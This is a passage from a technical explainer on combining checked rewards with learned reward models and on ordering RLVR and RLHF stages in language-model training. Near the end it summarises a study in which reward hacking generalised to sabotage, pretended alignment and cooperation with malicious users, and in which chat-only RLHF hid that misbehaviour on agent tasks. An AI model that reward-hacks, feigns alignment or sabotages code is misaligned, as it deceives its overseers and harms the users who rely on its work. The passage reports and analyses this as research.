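$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}$$

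If earning the reward is unrelated to safety, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. But suppose a model refuses a harmful programming request 80% of the time, and only complying can earn the reward of 1. With β at 0.5, the best policy would refuse 35% of the time.

The proof considers one prompt at a time, but training a network on mathematics also changes its answers to other prompts, including harmful ones that never appeared in training. The KL penalty offers little protection either, because Cho and colleagues set its weight, β, to 0.001 or less in their runs. A designer therefore has to test refusals before and after training instead of relying on the proof.

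The experiment also can't show whether RLVR preserves refusals better than preference tuning does, because Cho and colleagues did not test a preference-tuned version of any starting model.

### Winners and confounds

In most of these experiments, the training signal that more closely resembled the evaluator gave better results. Policies trained on the true reward usually did best when the true reward measured success, checklists did best when answers were scored against lists of requirements, and reward models did best when a judge compared whole answers. These results can still be valid, since the evaluator may measure what the designer wants. But a designer should ask whether her goal is more like a list of requirements or a judge's overall impression before she applies a result to her task.

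| Task | Better signal | Likely reason | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari and simulated robots (Christiano and colleagues) | Usually the true reward; human comparisons on Enduro | Judges rewarded progress before the first success | Evaluator: the true reward measured success |
| Walking over four terrains (Chen and colleagues) | About equal | Separate questions and shaping made the preferences more useful | Evaluator: the main measure covered only speed |
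| Choosing a gait (Clark and colleagues) | Preferences | A mood is hard to turn into exact numbers | Data: the program that ranked gaits knew the target |
| Summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Reward model | Shared words are a poor measure of quality | Evaluator: similar human judgements trained the reward model |
| Refusals (Mu and colleagues) | Rules | A written policy already existed | Evaluator: the measure followed that policy |
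| Explicit instructions (Viswanathan and colleagues) | Checklists | Each requirement gets its own check | Evaluator: the benchmarks resemble checklists |
| General chat (Viswanathan and colleagues) | Skywork reward model | It scores the answer as a whole | Evaluator: AI judges may share its tastes |
| Mathematics, easy-to-check answers (Aggarwal and colleagues) | Checker over reward model; trained judge best | Correctness is the goal | Data: the checker had the solutions and the reward model did not |
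| Mathematics, hard-to-check answers (Aggarwal and colleagues) | Checker and reward model tied; trained judge best | The checker rejected correct answers | Compute and data: the judge was larger and had practised on the policy's answers |
| Open-ended chat (Aggarwal and colleagues) | Self-judge, narrowly | It compared every pair of answers | Compute: 56 judgements per prompt against eight |
| Keeping refusals (Cho and colleagues) | RLVR over SFT; preference tuning not tested | RLVR trains on the model's own answers | Data: the SFT models used different examples |

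## Combining both signals in one reward

Most of those experiments compared a designed reward with a learned one, but many tasks need both. A designer can combine the two signals into one reward in at least five ways, which differ in what each signal determines. In the table, d is the designed reward, m is the learned score and σ is the sigmoid function.

| Method | Reward | Suits a task where |
|---|---|---|
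| Weighted sum | w₁d + w₂m | doing better on one signal can make up for doing worse on the other |
| Gate | 1 + σ(m) if the answer passes a check, otherwise 0 | a requirement is not negotiable |
| Learned correction | d plus a correction fitted to comparisons | a formula is roughly right and comparisons are scarce |
| Bounded transform | σ(m − m_ref), alone or as a term in another reward | very high learned scores are unreliable |
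| Potential | d + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ computed from m | d states the goal correctly but is nearly always zero |

### Adding the scores

A weighted sum is the easiest to write. Weng and colleagues add up their rubric score s_r, their overall score s_g and the share s_c of exact requirements that a program finds satisfied:

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

If a prompt has no requirement that a program can check, the reward leaves out s_c and the divisor is 1 + α. All three scores run from 0 to 1, so none dominates just because its numbers are larger.

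Suppose a good summary of 350 words scores 0.9 on the rubric and 0.9 overall but fails the length check, while a weak summary of 290 words scores 0.4 and 0.3 and passes. With α at 1, the rewards are 0.60 and 0.57, so the policy learns to write the summary that is too long. With α at 0, they are 0.45 and 0.70. Weng and colleagues lowered α steadily during training, shifting weight from the overall score to the rubric and the checks. Each check also counts for less when a prompt has more of them. If a prompt has four exact requirements, breaking one lowers the reward by only 1/12 when α is 1.

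Each of the four models trained on this reward improved on all five benchmarks, with average gains of between 4.7 and 8.7 points. The benchmarks include tests of exact requirements and tests of writing, so neither kind of score seems to have improved at the expense of the other. But a sum like this one is unsuitable if an overrun is never acceptable, however good the summary.

Reward models trained on comparisons have no fixed scale, so their scores are harder to add to other rewards. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes open reasoning models that Nvidia trained in stages. In the stage that used a reward model, the team wanted to stop the policy from mixing other languages into its answers to English prompts. A fixed penalty might not outweigh an unbounded score, so they gave every mixed-language answer the lowest score in the batch minus 10.

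This works, but it has a side effect in GRPO. Suppose seven answers score from 1 to 4 in steps of 0.5, and the eighth mixes languages and gets −13. The standard deviation rises from 1.0 to 5.2, so the advantage gap between the best and worst of the seven shrinks from 3.0 to about 0.6. From that group, the model learns mainly to avoid mixing languages and very little about which of the other answers readers would like.

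### Paying for quality only after a check

Wang and colleagues had a different problem when they trained their models to follow exact instructions. In early experiments, the whole reward came from a program that checked whether answers followed the instructions, and the answers became worse by human standards. Their example is a summary that stays within a 300-word limit but is badly written. They give no figures for how much worse the answers became.

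For models that always reason before answering, they used the gating described earlier, with the preference score as the extra term:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(\hat m_i) & \text{if answer } i \text{ passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here m̂ᵢ is the reward model's score after subtracting the mean of the group and dividing by its standard deviation. Take a group of four summaries in which one summary of each length is well liked and the other is not:

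| Summary | Check | m̂ | Check + m̂ | Check + σ(m̂) | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, liked | 1 | +1 | 2 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Within the limit, disliked | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Too long, liked | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Too long, disliked | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.27 | 0 |

Under the plain sum, the well-liked failure gets a higher reward than the disliked pass. Their advantages in GRPO are +0.45 and −0.45, so training would make well-liked but overlong summaries more likely. With the gate, the disliked pass has an advantage of +0.68 and both failures have −0.98.

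The sigmoid would have corrected the ranking without the gate, because it always adds less than the 1 point for passing. The gate matters when all four summaries are too long. Without it, the sum of the check and the sigmoid still gives the best-liked summary the highest reward, which is a bad idea if readers like long summaries. With the gate, all four rewards are 0 and none of the summaries is favoured, so Verma's advice to start with partial credit and gate the reward later applies here too.

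When every answer in a group stays within the length limit, the rewards differ only in their preference scores. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which scales up even small differences to a standard deviation of 1. As the model learns to meet the limit, this happens in more groups, and training gradually becomes ordinary preference tuning, with its usual risk of over-optimisation.

The gate also ranks individual answers, while training maximizes the policy's average reward over many answers. Suppose one policy keeps to the limit 90% of the time but writes disliked summaries, and another keeps to it 70% of the time and writes well-liked ones. Their average rewards are 0.9 × 1.27 = 1.14 and 0.7 × 1.73 = 1.21, so training favors the policy that breaks the limit more often. If passing is worth 5 instead of 1, the averages become 4.74 and 4.01, and training favors the other policy.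 A designer who cares a great deal about the limit should therefore raise the reward for passing as well as using a gate.

Wang and colleagues don't report a comparison between the gate and the plain check, and scores on a general preference benchmark still fell by a few points with the gate. As another remedy, for a model that can answer with or without reasoning first, they kept the plain check but trained on it only in the mode without reasoning, where they expected fewer low-quality answers.

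### Correcting a formula with comparisons

In a sum or a gate, the designer decides how much the learned score counts. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, leave that to the comparisons. They start from a reward r₀ that the designer already has, called the prior, and add a learned correction r′:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'(s,a,r_0(s,a))$$

They put this total into the Bradley–Terry formula and train only r′. Suppose the prior gives the first clip a total of −2 and the second −3, and the judge prefers the second. The prior alone gives that choice a probability of 27%. If training adds 1 to the second clip's total and subtracts 1 from the first's, the probability rises to 73%. Where the prior already predicts people's choices well, the correction can stay small.

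Cao and colleagues tried several kinds of prior, including simple hand-written distances, code from GPT-5 and rewards inferred from demonstrations. These priors may need correcting. For example, GPT-5's reward for a two-legged walker added separate scores for speed, upright posture and height, so a robot that stood still at the right height received half the maximum reward. The benchmark's own reward multiplies posture by speed, so standing still gets a much lower reward.

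The experiments covered eight simulated tasks, including pressing buttons, opening doors and walking. Six used exact measurements of the robot and its surroundings, and two used camera images. A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons. With all three kinds of prior, the robots learned faster than with PEBBLE, a standard method that learns the whole reward from comparisons. On two of the tasks, policies trained on a prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, and adding the correction raised this to 100%.

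Adding a hand-written or GPT-5 prior greatly reduced the number of labels needed. The usual schedule collects 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps, or 5,000 over a run of 500,000 steps. When Cao and colleagues collected either 5 comparisons every 5,000 steps or 50 every 20,000, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% without a prior but stayed at 85% or more with either of these priors. The prior from demonstrations did worse with so few labels, apparently because the demonstrations covered too few situations.

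A good prior also protects against wrong labels, up to a point. On the button task, with 10% of the labels wrong, a method that learned from comparisons alone succeeded 16% of the time, and adding a hand-written prior raised this to 99%. With 15% wrong, the prior raised success from 2% to 46%.

#### When the prior is wrong

Cao and colleagues also reversed the sign of a hand-written prior, so that it rewarded moving away from the goal. A policy trained on this prior alone learned nothing useful, but one trained with the correction reached 100% success. The correction receives the prior's value as an input, so it can learn that low values indicate preferred behaviour. The method also worked with a prior made of random numbers.

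These tests were easier than they sound because the hand-written priors were already small. The correction can add or subtract at most 1 at each step, so if a prior gives a reward of 10 for something people dislike, the correction can reduce that only to 9. Cao and colleagues shrink priors whose values vary widely for this reason. A designer who uses her own formula should check that the correction is large enough to overturn it.

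The evidence from real people is limited. Five volunteers made 400 comparisons on a window-opening task, and the robot learned faster with a prior than without one. But the screen showed the volunteers each clip's total reward, so their choices may have been closer to the program's than unaided judgements would be. After 600,000 steps of training in simulation, the method's policy succeeded on 85% of attempts at a pick-and-reach task on a real robot arm, while PEBBLE's policy never succeeded. The comparisons in that experiment again came from the true reward.

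### Limiting the learned score

The correction in Residual Reward Models has fixed limits, and so does the preference term in the gate. Fu and colleagues argue for such limits in general and propose two design rules. A reward should have an upper bound, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference As Reward, is the sigmoid described earlier, averaged over M reference answers:

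$$r = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \sigma\big(m(x,y) - m(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}^{k})\big)$$

By the Bradley–Terry formula, each term is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a reader would prefer the new answer to the reference.

Bounding the reward limits how much one error in the reward model can affect the trained policy. Suppose a good summary scores 2, a reference answer scores 0, and nonsense that exploits a flaw in the reward model scores 10. With β at 0.1, the best policy for the raw score multiplies the odds of writing the nonsense instead of the good summary by e⁸⁰. With the sigmoid, the nonsense gets a reward of 1.00 and the good summary gets 0.88, which multiplies the odds by only about 3.3, so a model that almost never wrote the nonsense before training will still almost never write it afterward.

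Fu and colleagues tested both rules by training Gemma2-2B with PPO. When they used the raw score, answers began to get worse once it passed about 6. Capping the score reduced this decline, which supports the first rule. To test the second rule, they tried a sigmoid without subtracting the reference score, so training started at an arbitrary point on the curve. This did worse, as did a curve that rose slowly at first and then levelled off abruptly.

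The table gives length-controlled win rates against the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The last column uses the version of each policy that did best on a separate test set during training.

| Reward | After one pass through the data (%) | Best version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1 | 70.5 |
| Clipped around the running mean | 0.0 | 70.6 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 69.0 |
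| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 72.2 |
| Preference As Reward | 70.8 | 69.4 |

Preference As Reward gives the designer much more time in which to stop training, though it doesn't produce a better model than the raw score does at its best. The extra time is valuable if she can't test the policy often. The method's performance also held up over a second pass through the data, when rescaling failed, and it needed only one reference answer. The paper's abstract gives its lead over the other methods as at least 5 points, but the lead over rescaling is 3.8 points in this table and 4.4 without length control.

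Clipping probably failed because its limits follow the running mean, so they rise with the policy's scores instead of keeping the scores below a fixed level.

The case for a bounded transform is weaker with GRPO. Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they trained with GRPO on the raw score, and their transform helped only slightly. They suggest that large scores destabilise the extra network PPO uses to predict the reward. Wang and colleagues also used GRPO with untransformed scores, from a 72-billion-parameter reward model that they considered good enough. A designer who uses PPO with a small reward model has the most to gain from a bounded transform.

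#### The log-sigmoid

The log-sigmoid in the table comes from *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues. In the version that Fu and colleagues tested, the reward is

$$r = \log \sigma(m - m_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where m_ref is an estimate of the score that 85% of reference answers fall below. The reward can't rise above 0, but it has no lower limit. Improving an answer from 6 points below the reference to 4 points below adds almost 2 to the reward, while improving it from 4 points above to 6 points above adds less than 0.02. The policy therefore gains most by repairing its worst answers.

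The log-sigmoid is useful for adding up several learned scores. Suppose one answer beats its reference by 6 points on readability but falls short by 2 on accuracy, and a second answer beats it by 1.5 on both. The plain sums are 4 and 3, so the first answer scores higher. The sums of the log-sigmoids are −2.13 and −0.40, so the second scores higher. If the two judgements are independent, the sum of the log-sigmoids is the log of the probability that an answer beats the reference on both, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities.

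In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, the log-sigmoid had the highest peak win rate but fell below the starting model by the end of training. Its high reference point may be part of the reason, because the log-sigmoid reward keeps increasing with the score after Preference As Reward has levelled off.

### Charging for length

Reward models often overrate long answers, and the simplest remedy is to subtract a charge λ for each word:

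$$r = m - \lambda L$$

L is the number of words, and λ is the penalty per word. If a reward model adds 0.2 points for every 100 words that readers don't value, a λ of 0.002 cancels the bias. But the same penalty applies when a question needs a long answer, so a given λ suits some prompts better than others.

If the designer also uses a sigmoid, she has to decide whether to subtract the length penalty inside or outside it. If 100 extra words carry a penalty of 0.2, subtracting it inside the sigmoid lowers the reward for an answer that ties with the reference from 0.50 to 0.45, but lowers the reward for one that is 4 points ahead only from 0.982 to 0.978. The penalty therefore has little effect once the policy is scoring well. Outside the sigmoid, both answers lose the full 0.2. The second answer could never make up for that with a higher score, which could add at most 0.018. A penalty outside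 the sigmoid therefore stays effective late in training, but λ should be much smaller.

Another approach is to train the reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and to use only the quality output in reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues tested one such method, ODIN. Its best version did about as well as the other methods they compared, but after one pass through the data, its answers were four times as long as the SFT model's and never beat them.

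Developers can also set a maximum response length. When Wang and colleagues trained against a reward model, they stopped each response at about 12,000 tokens and had the reward model score whatever the policy had written. Unfinished reasoning usually scored badly, so the policy learned to be briefer. In mathematics, between 30% and 50% of responses exceeded the first limit of 24,000 tokens, and giving all of them 0 would have penalized long reasoning on hard problems. They therefore left those responses out of the updates until most responses fit within the limit, then raised it to 32,000 tokens and gave 0 to any that still exceeded it.

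None of this is necessary for the 300-word summary, because the user has stated a limit and a gate can enforce it without anyone guessing the right penalty per word.

### Guiding exploration with a judge's score

In all the combinations so far, the learned score helps to define the goal. If a designer trusts her check but it almost never gives a reward, she can use the learned score as a shaping potential instead. The learned score then affects what the learner explores first, but only the check determines which policy is best.

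Müller and Kudenko built such a potential for simulated robot arms. A vision-language model looks at two camera images and a one-line description of the goal, and picks the image that shows more progress. A network fitted to these choices gives every image a score m, and the potential is

$$\Phi(s) = 0.9\,\sigma(m(s))$$

with 0 for terminal states. The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the learner still gains at least 0.1 on that step after losing the potential of the state it leaves.

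On seven tasks, the potential sped up learning compared with the sparse reward alone, though only slightly on two of them. Adding the learned score directly to the sparse reward worked about as well as the potential on two tasks, but on three others it interfered with learning a good policy. On the button-pressing task, the potential outperformed a dense reward written by experts.

The vision-language models were small, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, and not very accurate. They picked the right image between 48% and 75% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 49.5% for always picking the first image. One model chose the second image in at least 80% of pairs. On the two tasks where accuracy was no better than chance, the potential still didn't lower performance below that of the sparse reward.

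To see how much accuracy matters, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. On a door-opening task, learning became clearly faster once at least 60% of the answers were right. With every answer wrong, the learner started more slowly but still improved on the true reward, as the theorem suggests, and ended up ahead of the learner with no shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that any potential may make the learner explore more widely. Part of the benefit may therefore not depend on the judge's accuracy, but they didn't compare their method with a simple bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

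A potential also loses some of what a judge could contribute. If the judge gives smooth movements higher scores but the check doesn't measure them, smoothness won't affect which policy is best. GRPO cancels potentials in single-answer tasks, as shown earlier, so the method is mainly useful for robots and agents that take many steps.

Hounwanou and colleagues propose a similar role for a language model. The model splits a task into subgoals and rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current one, and this rating serves as the potential. Their only test of this potential is the check on three states described earlier. In their only training run, they switched the shaping off because calling the model about twice per step would have taken weeks on their hardware. The run used only the subgoals, and the agent never advanced past the first because the model's wording didn't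 match the phrases the completion check recognised.

Their formula also has a gap. It scores both ends of a step against the same subgoal g:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',g) - \Phi(s,g)$$

When the subgoal changes from g to g′, the next step subtracts Φ(s′,g′), but the previous step added Φ(s′,g), so the two terms no longer cancel. If the agent has just completed g and has made no progress on g′, it keeps a bonus of almost 1 for the change. An agent that could trigger such changes repeatedly might collect the bonus instead of finishing the task. Using γΦ(s′,g′) − Φ(s,g) as the shaping reward restores the cancellation.

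## Using the two methods in sequence

A designer who trains on each signal in a separate stage doesn't have to weigh one score against the other. But every stage changes the same model, so a later stage can weaken what the model learned in an earlier one, and the designer has to choose an order.

Recent open models follow two patterns set by earlier models. Tülu 3 had its preference stage before RLVR, while DeepSeek-R1 had most of its RLVR first. Lambert credits Tülu 3's preference stage with raising chat benchmark scores by a lot and improving skills learned in SFT, such as mathematics and coding.

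### Preferences first

Wang and colleagues trained the Nemotron-Cascade models with RLHF directly after SFT, then ran separate RLVR stages for following exact instructions, mathematics, competitive programming and software repair. They started with RLHF because it made the models' answers shorter and less repetitive. The table follows their 8-billion-parameter model that always reasons before answering, up to the programming stage.

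| Benchmark | SFT | RLHF | Instructions | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 85.4 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 80.2 | 81.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 59.6 | 70.3 | 69.0 | 71.2 | 74.3 |

The RLHF stage raised the programming score by 10.7 points, even though it contained no mathematics or programming prompts. The programming stage added only 3.1 points. This may be partly because RLHF came first, when the score had the most room to improve.

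Shorter answers probably explain some of the gain too. Wang and colleagues found that small and medium-sized SFT models left 15–20% of their AIME solutions unfinished at a 32,000-token limit. A model that solves 80% of the problems it finishes would score 68% if it left 15% unfinished and 76% if it left 5% unfinished, even if its reasoning were no better. The scores in the table come from tests with a 64,000-token limit, which would cut off fewer solutions, so there may be other causes as well.

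RLHF lowered the model's IFEval score by 20.8 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to some RLHF prompts resembling those in IFEval and to the reward model favouring qualities that can conflict with strict instructions. The next stage trained the model to follow exact instructions, using the gated reward described earlier, and more than made up the loss. An early stage can therefore weaken a skill substantially without harming the finished model, if the developers know about the loss and a later stage trains the same skill.

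### Preferences last

Chang and colleagues put RLHF last among the eight stages for Rufus-Air. They ordered the stages mainly by how easily a policy could exploit each reward, starting with the hardest to exploit, so reasoning and programming came directly after SFT. They made an exception for instruction following, which came early even though an AI judge scored it. The model already followed instructions fairly well, which left little room for reward hacking, and they saw no serious cases in that stage.

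The final RLHF stage raised the Arena-Hard v2 score from 83.1 to 89.1 on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 on creative writing. The benchmarks the team monitored during the stage moved by at most 1.3 points. IFBench, a test of following exact instructions, rose from 80.0 to 80.7, AIME 2024 fell from 85.0 to 83.75, and AIME 2025 stayed at 90.0.

Those three benchmarks don't cover everything the model had learned. On Seal-0, which tests whether a model can find facts when web searches return conflicting results, the score fell from 54.0 after the search stage to 51.4 after RLHF, the only remaining stage. Scores on two other search benchmarks hardly changed, so the drop may be noise, but a team that relied on the monitored scores would have missed it.

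Running RLHF last makes it easier to recover if the policy learns to exploit the reward. A trick learned in an early RLHF stage carries over into every later stage, whereas developers can remove one learned in the last stage by returning to an earlier checkpoint, losing only part of one stage. Chang and colleagues argue that this order shortens the time the policy spends training on a reward it can exploit, but thirty rounds of RLHF are the same amount of training at any point in the sequence, and the team stopped at round 29. The disadvantage of running RLHF last is that no later stage can repair what it damages.

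### Both signals at once

Training for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models also ends with RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes SFT, then reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once, then RLHF. For the larger model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the main reinforcement learning stage covered 21 training environments, including mathematics, programming, safety, chat and tool use. Throughout that stage, the developers also used a reward model trained on human preferences, so the final RLHF stage continued preference training that had already begun.

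NVIDIA reports that, in developing Nemotron 3 Super, training on a single environment caused severe regressions on other benchmarks, while training on all environments together gave stable gains. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), which covers the whole model family, adds that joint training was less prone to reward hacking than the company's earlier staged approach. Neither account gives figures for the staged approach.

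Mixing mathematics and chat prompts in each batch could help because an update that improves chat but worsens mathematics would lower the reward on part of the batch. In a separate RLHF stage, nothing in the data penalizes that update. A designer who finds that RLHF weakens reasoning can therefore mix the two kinds of prompt instead of running RLHF alone.

The main arguments for separate stages are practical. A program can check a mathematical answer quickly, but Wang and colleagues at first needed 1,172 seconds to test one batch of programs. Running the tests in parallel with other work cut this to 416 seconds. In a joint run, the quick tasks may have to wait for the slow ones. The stages also needed different length limits, from 12,000 tokens in RLHF to 44,000 to 48,000 in programming. Even the developers of Nemotron 3 Super ran a separate stage for software engineering, because each attempt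 took much longer than in other tasks.

### Why one team reversed its order

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, argue that no order is best for every model, because the right order depends on how a model behaves and which skills interfere with one another during training. Several of them had worked on the first Nemotron-Cascade, which was trained on exact instructions after RLHF. For the new model, they moved that training to the first stage of reinforcement learning.

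The researchers had found that training on exact instructions made answers less appealing to readers, while their new form of RLHF had almost no effect on how well the model followed instructions. It therefore made sense to train instruction following as hard as possible first and let later stages make the answers appealing again. The model scored 83.1 on IFBench after the first stage and still scored 82.9 after six more, one of which was RLHF.

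RLHF badly reduced instruction following in the first Nemotron-Cascade, and the new version changed three things that could limit this damage. The old reward model gave each answer a single score, while the new one reasons about two answers and then compares them. Wang and colleagues had predicted that such a model would reduce the damage. But the new RLHF stage also ran for about 30 steps instead of 800, and it used a KL penalty, which the old one did not. A short stage that keeps the policy close to its starting point would do less damage with any reward model. Yang and colleagues don't separate the effects of these changes.

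Wang and colleagues ran RLHF on a mixture of answers with and without reasoning, and recommended this for models that offer both modes. When Yang and colleagues tried the mixture on the new model, it damaged instruction following so much that the model could not fully recover its earlier gains. They therefore used only answers with reasoning.

Developers have compared a few orders directly:

| Comparison | Developers | Result |
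|---|---|---|
| RLHF before or after mathematics and programming | Wang and colleagues | Starting mathematics from the RLHF model gave better results in fewer steps |
| RLHF before or after exact instructions | Wang and colleagues | RLHF second was much worse |
| Mathematics directly after RLHF, or after a stage on instructions | Wang and colleagues | Very similar |
| Exact instructions after SFT, or after a reasoning stage | Chang and colleagues | The model gained more after the reasoning stage |

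Wang and colleagues describe their three results without giving scores for the orders they rejected. Yang and colleagues later chose the opposite of the second result, and don't report trying the old order on the new model. Chang and colleagues say that their full order worked but that they haven't shown it to be the best.

Nemotron-Cascade 2, trained mostly in separate stages, and Nemotron 3 Nano, trained jointly, started from the same pretrained model. The staged model did better on nearly every benchmark, with 87.2 against 68.3 on LiveCodeBench v6 and 82.9 against 71.5 on IFBench. These results show that a staged recipe can work very well, but they don't show that the stages caused the improvement, because the staged model also had different SFT data and an extra stage that copied skills from earlier checkpoints. It wasn't purely staged either, since Yang and colleagues trained it on science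 questions, tool use and structured output together after finding that these tasks didn't interfere with each other.

### Which prompts go to which signal

Whatever the order, the designer has to decide which prompts to use with each reward. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues included mathematics problems in the RLHF stage, which lowered their model's AIME 2025 score by 2%. A reward model can score a well-presented wrong answer above a clumsy correct one, whereas a checker in a later stage would not. The team then removed both mathematics and competitive programming from RLHF.

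They also found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made RLHF unstable, and in some runs training collapsed. They therefore took all their RLHF prompts from that data.

Chang and colleagues used an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, and report three choices of prompts that failed:

- Prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harm, damaged programming and instruction following when the team used the set unfiltered.
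- Prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied public dataset, were hard for the reward model to score consistently. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
- Prompts with complex instructions or agent tasks were unsuitable because the reward model couldn't tell reliably whether an answer met all the requirements.

The team returned to HH-RLHF and removed entries with missing, empty or otherwise broken answers, which left 75,815 of 112,052. RLHF used only the prompts from these entries. The policy generated new answers, and the reward model scored them.

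Wang and colleagues included HelpSteer3 in the training data for their own 72-billion-parameter reward model and drew their RLHF prompts from the same data mixture, so the dataset was not bad in itself. Whether a prompt belongs in RLHF therefore seems to depend on the reward model as well as the prompt. A team that switches to a smaller reward model may have to remove prompts that worked before.

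The request for a summary in at most 300 words is hard to place because it needs both signals. The designer can use requests with explicit limits in the instruction stage, with the gated reward, and leave them out of RLHF. During RLHF, the model can then learn what readers like from summary requests without a limit.

### Forgetting between stages

Wang and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to cause less forgetting than SFT. In SFT, each update moves the model towards a fixed set of example answers, which excludes examples from earlier stages unless developers add them again. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so old habits keep appearing and persist if they are still rewarded. Different rewards also overlap, since less repetition and fewer invented facts improve almost any answer. Wang and colleagues expect forgetting mainly where two rewards conflict on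 similar prompts, as the rewards for RLHF and exact instructions did.

The argument about old habits does not cover habits that never appear during a training stage. In a mathematics stage, for example, the model writes only mathematical answers, so the reward does nothing to preserve its conversational habits. Those habits survive only if the updates for mathematics happen not to change them.

In practice, the gains from RLHF mostly lasted through the later stages. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.3 on ArenaHard after RLHF and the stage on exact instructions, and 85.4 after the mathematics and programming stages, which had no conversation prompts and no preference score in their rewards. The instruction stage is a weaker test of forgetting because it used requests from real conversations and its gated reward included the preference score.

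Rufus-Air also seems to have kept its early gains, though the measurements are noisy. After the reasoning stage, the model scored 73.5 on GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, and two stages later it scored 73.4. Its AIME 2026 score went from 87.4 to 87.1. But the checkpoint between those two scored 67.9 on GPQA, and a second GPQA measurement of the later checkpoint gave 71.1. Differences of two or three points between stages may therefore mean very little.

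Forgetting can also appear in a use the developers didn't test. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) describes reward models built from the Tülu 3 checkpoints released after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Starting from the SFT checkpoint instead of the base model improved the reward model's accuracy on reasoning by about 8.5%, but the later stages reversed most of this gain, which is surprising because the RLVR stage concentrated on mathematics. The result concerns how well a checkpoint can learn to judge answers, which may differ from how well it solves problems.

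### What a late preference stage can repair

Developers who run RLHF late in training often expect it to correct unwanted behavior learned during RLVR. Chang and colleagues noticed that their model's answers had grown longer over SFT and RLVR without becoming more useful. None of the earlier stages had checked the final answers for harmful or incoherent content either. The team used RLHF to address both problems, with a length penalty to keep answers short.

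The creative-writing score rose by 14.4 points to 53.0, still below the 60.3 scored by GLM-4.5-Air, which another team trained from the same base model. It isn't clear how much of the original weakness came from RLVR, because Chang and colleagues report no creative-writing score for the checkpoints before the search stage.

Reward hacking can leave more serious problems. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in real coding environments where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims, and try to sabotage code when it worked as a programming agent, although the training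 had never rewarded any of these behaviors.

The researchers then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well in tests that resembled chat but continued to misbehave on agent tasks, where it acted through tools. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that RLHF had solved the problem.

This pattern makes sense if RLHF mainly changes behaviour in situations like those in its prompts. If the prompts are all conversations, the model never attempts sabotage during RLHF, so the reward model can't penalise it. The researchers found that they could reduce the misbehaviour by using more varied RLHF prompts, by preventing the cheating, or by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. This last method stopped the cheating from generalising to other kinds of misbehaviour.

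The study used a model that had been told how to cheat, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to the same result. But its finding about prompts applies directly to pipelines like Rufus-Air's. Chang and colleagues ran RLHF after three stages of agent training, and had to leave agent tasks out of it because their reward model couldn't score them. They don't report any such misbehaviour, but if their model had learned a harmful behaviour during agent training, RLHF on conversations would have been a poor way to remove it.

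### Merging stages by distillation

Yang and colleagues accept that ordering the stages well reduces forgetting but doesn't eliminate it. In their experience, some RLVR stages shortened the model's reasoning and made it worse at mathematics, while RLHF could weaken instruction following. They therefore added a distillation stage, in which a student model learns to imitate teacher models. The teachers were earlier checkpoints of the same model, each chosen for its strength in one area.

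For each prompt, the student writes an answer, and the teacher for that area reads it. Each token y_t then receives an advantage

$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

where s_t is the prompt and the text so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is log 2, or +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.39. When the two models agree, it is 0. Averaged over the tokens the student might write next, the advantage is the negative of the KL divergence between student and teacher, so the student does best by matching the teacher exactly.

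Unlike in GRPO, every token gets its own advantage. The student also trains on its own answers, so it gets corrections for the mistakes it makes.

Yang and colleagues used three teachers. The first was a checkpoint trained with RLHF directly after SFT. The second came from the training stages on exact instructions and mixed tasks. The third, for mathematics, was the SFT checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning, so the student could recover mathematical skill by copying an earlier version of itself.

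They compared distillation with RLHF from the same starting checkpoint on Arena-Hard v2:

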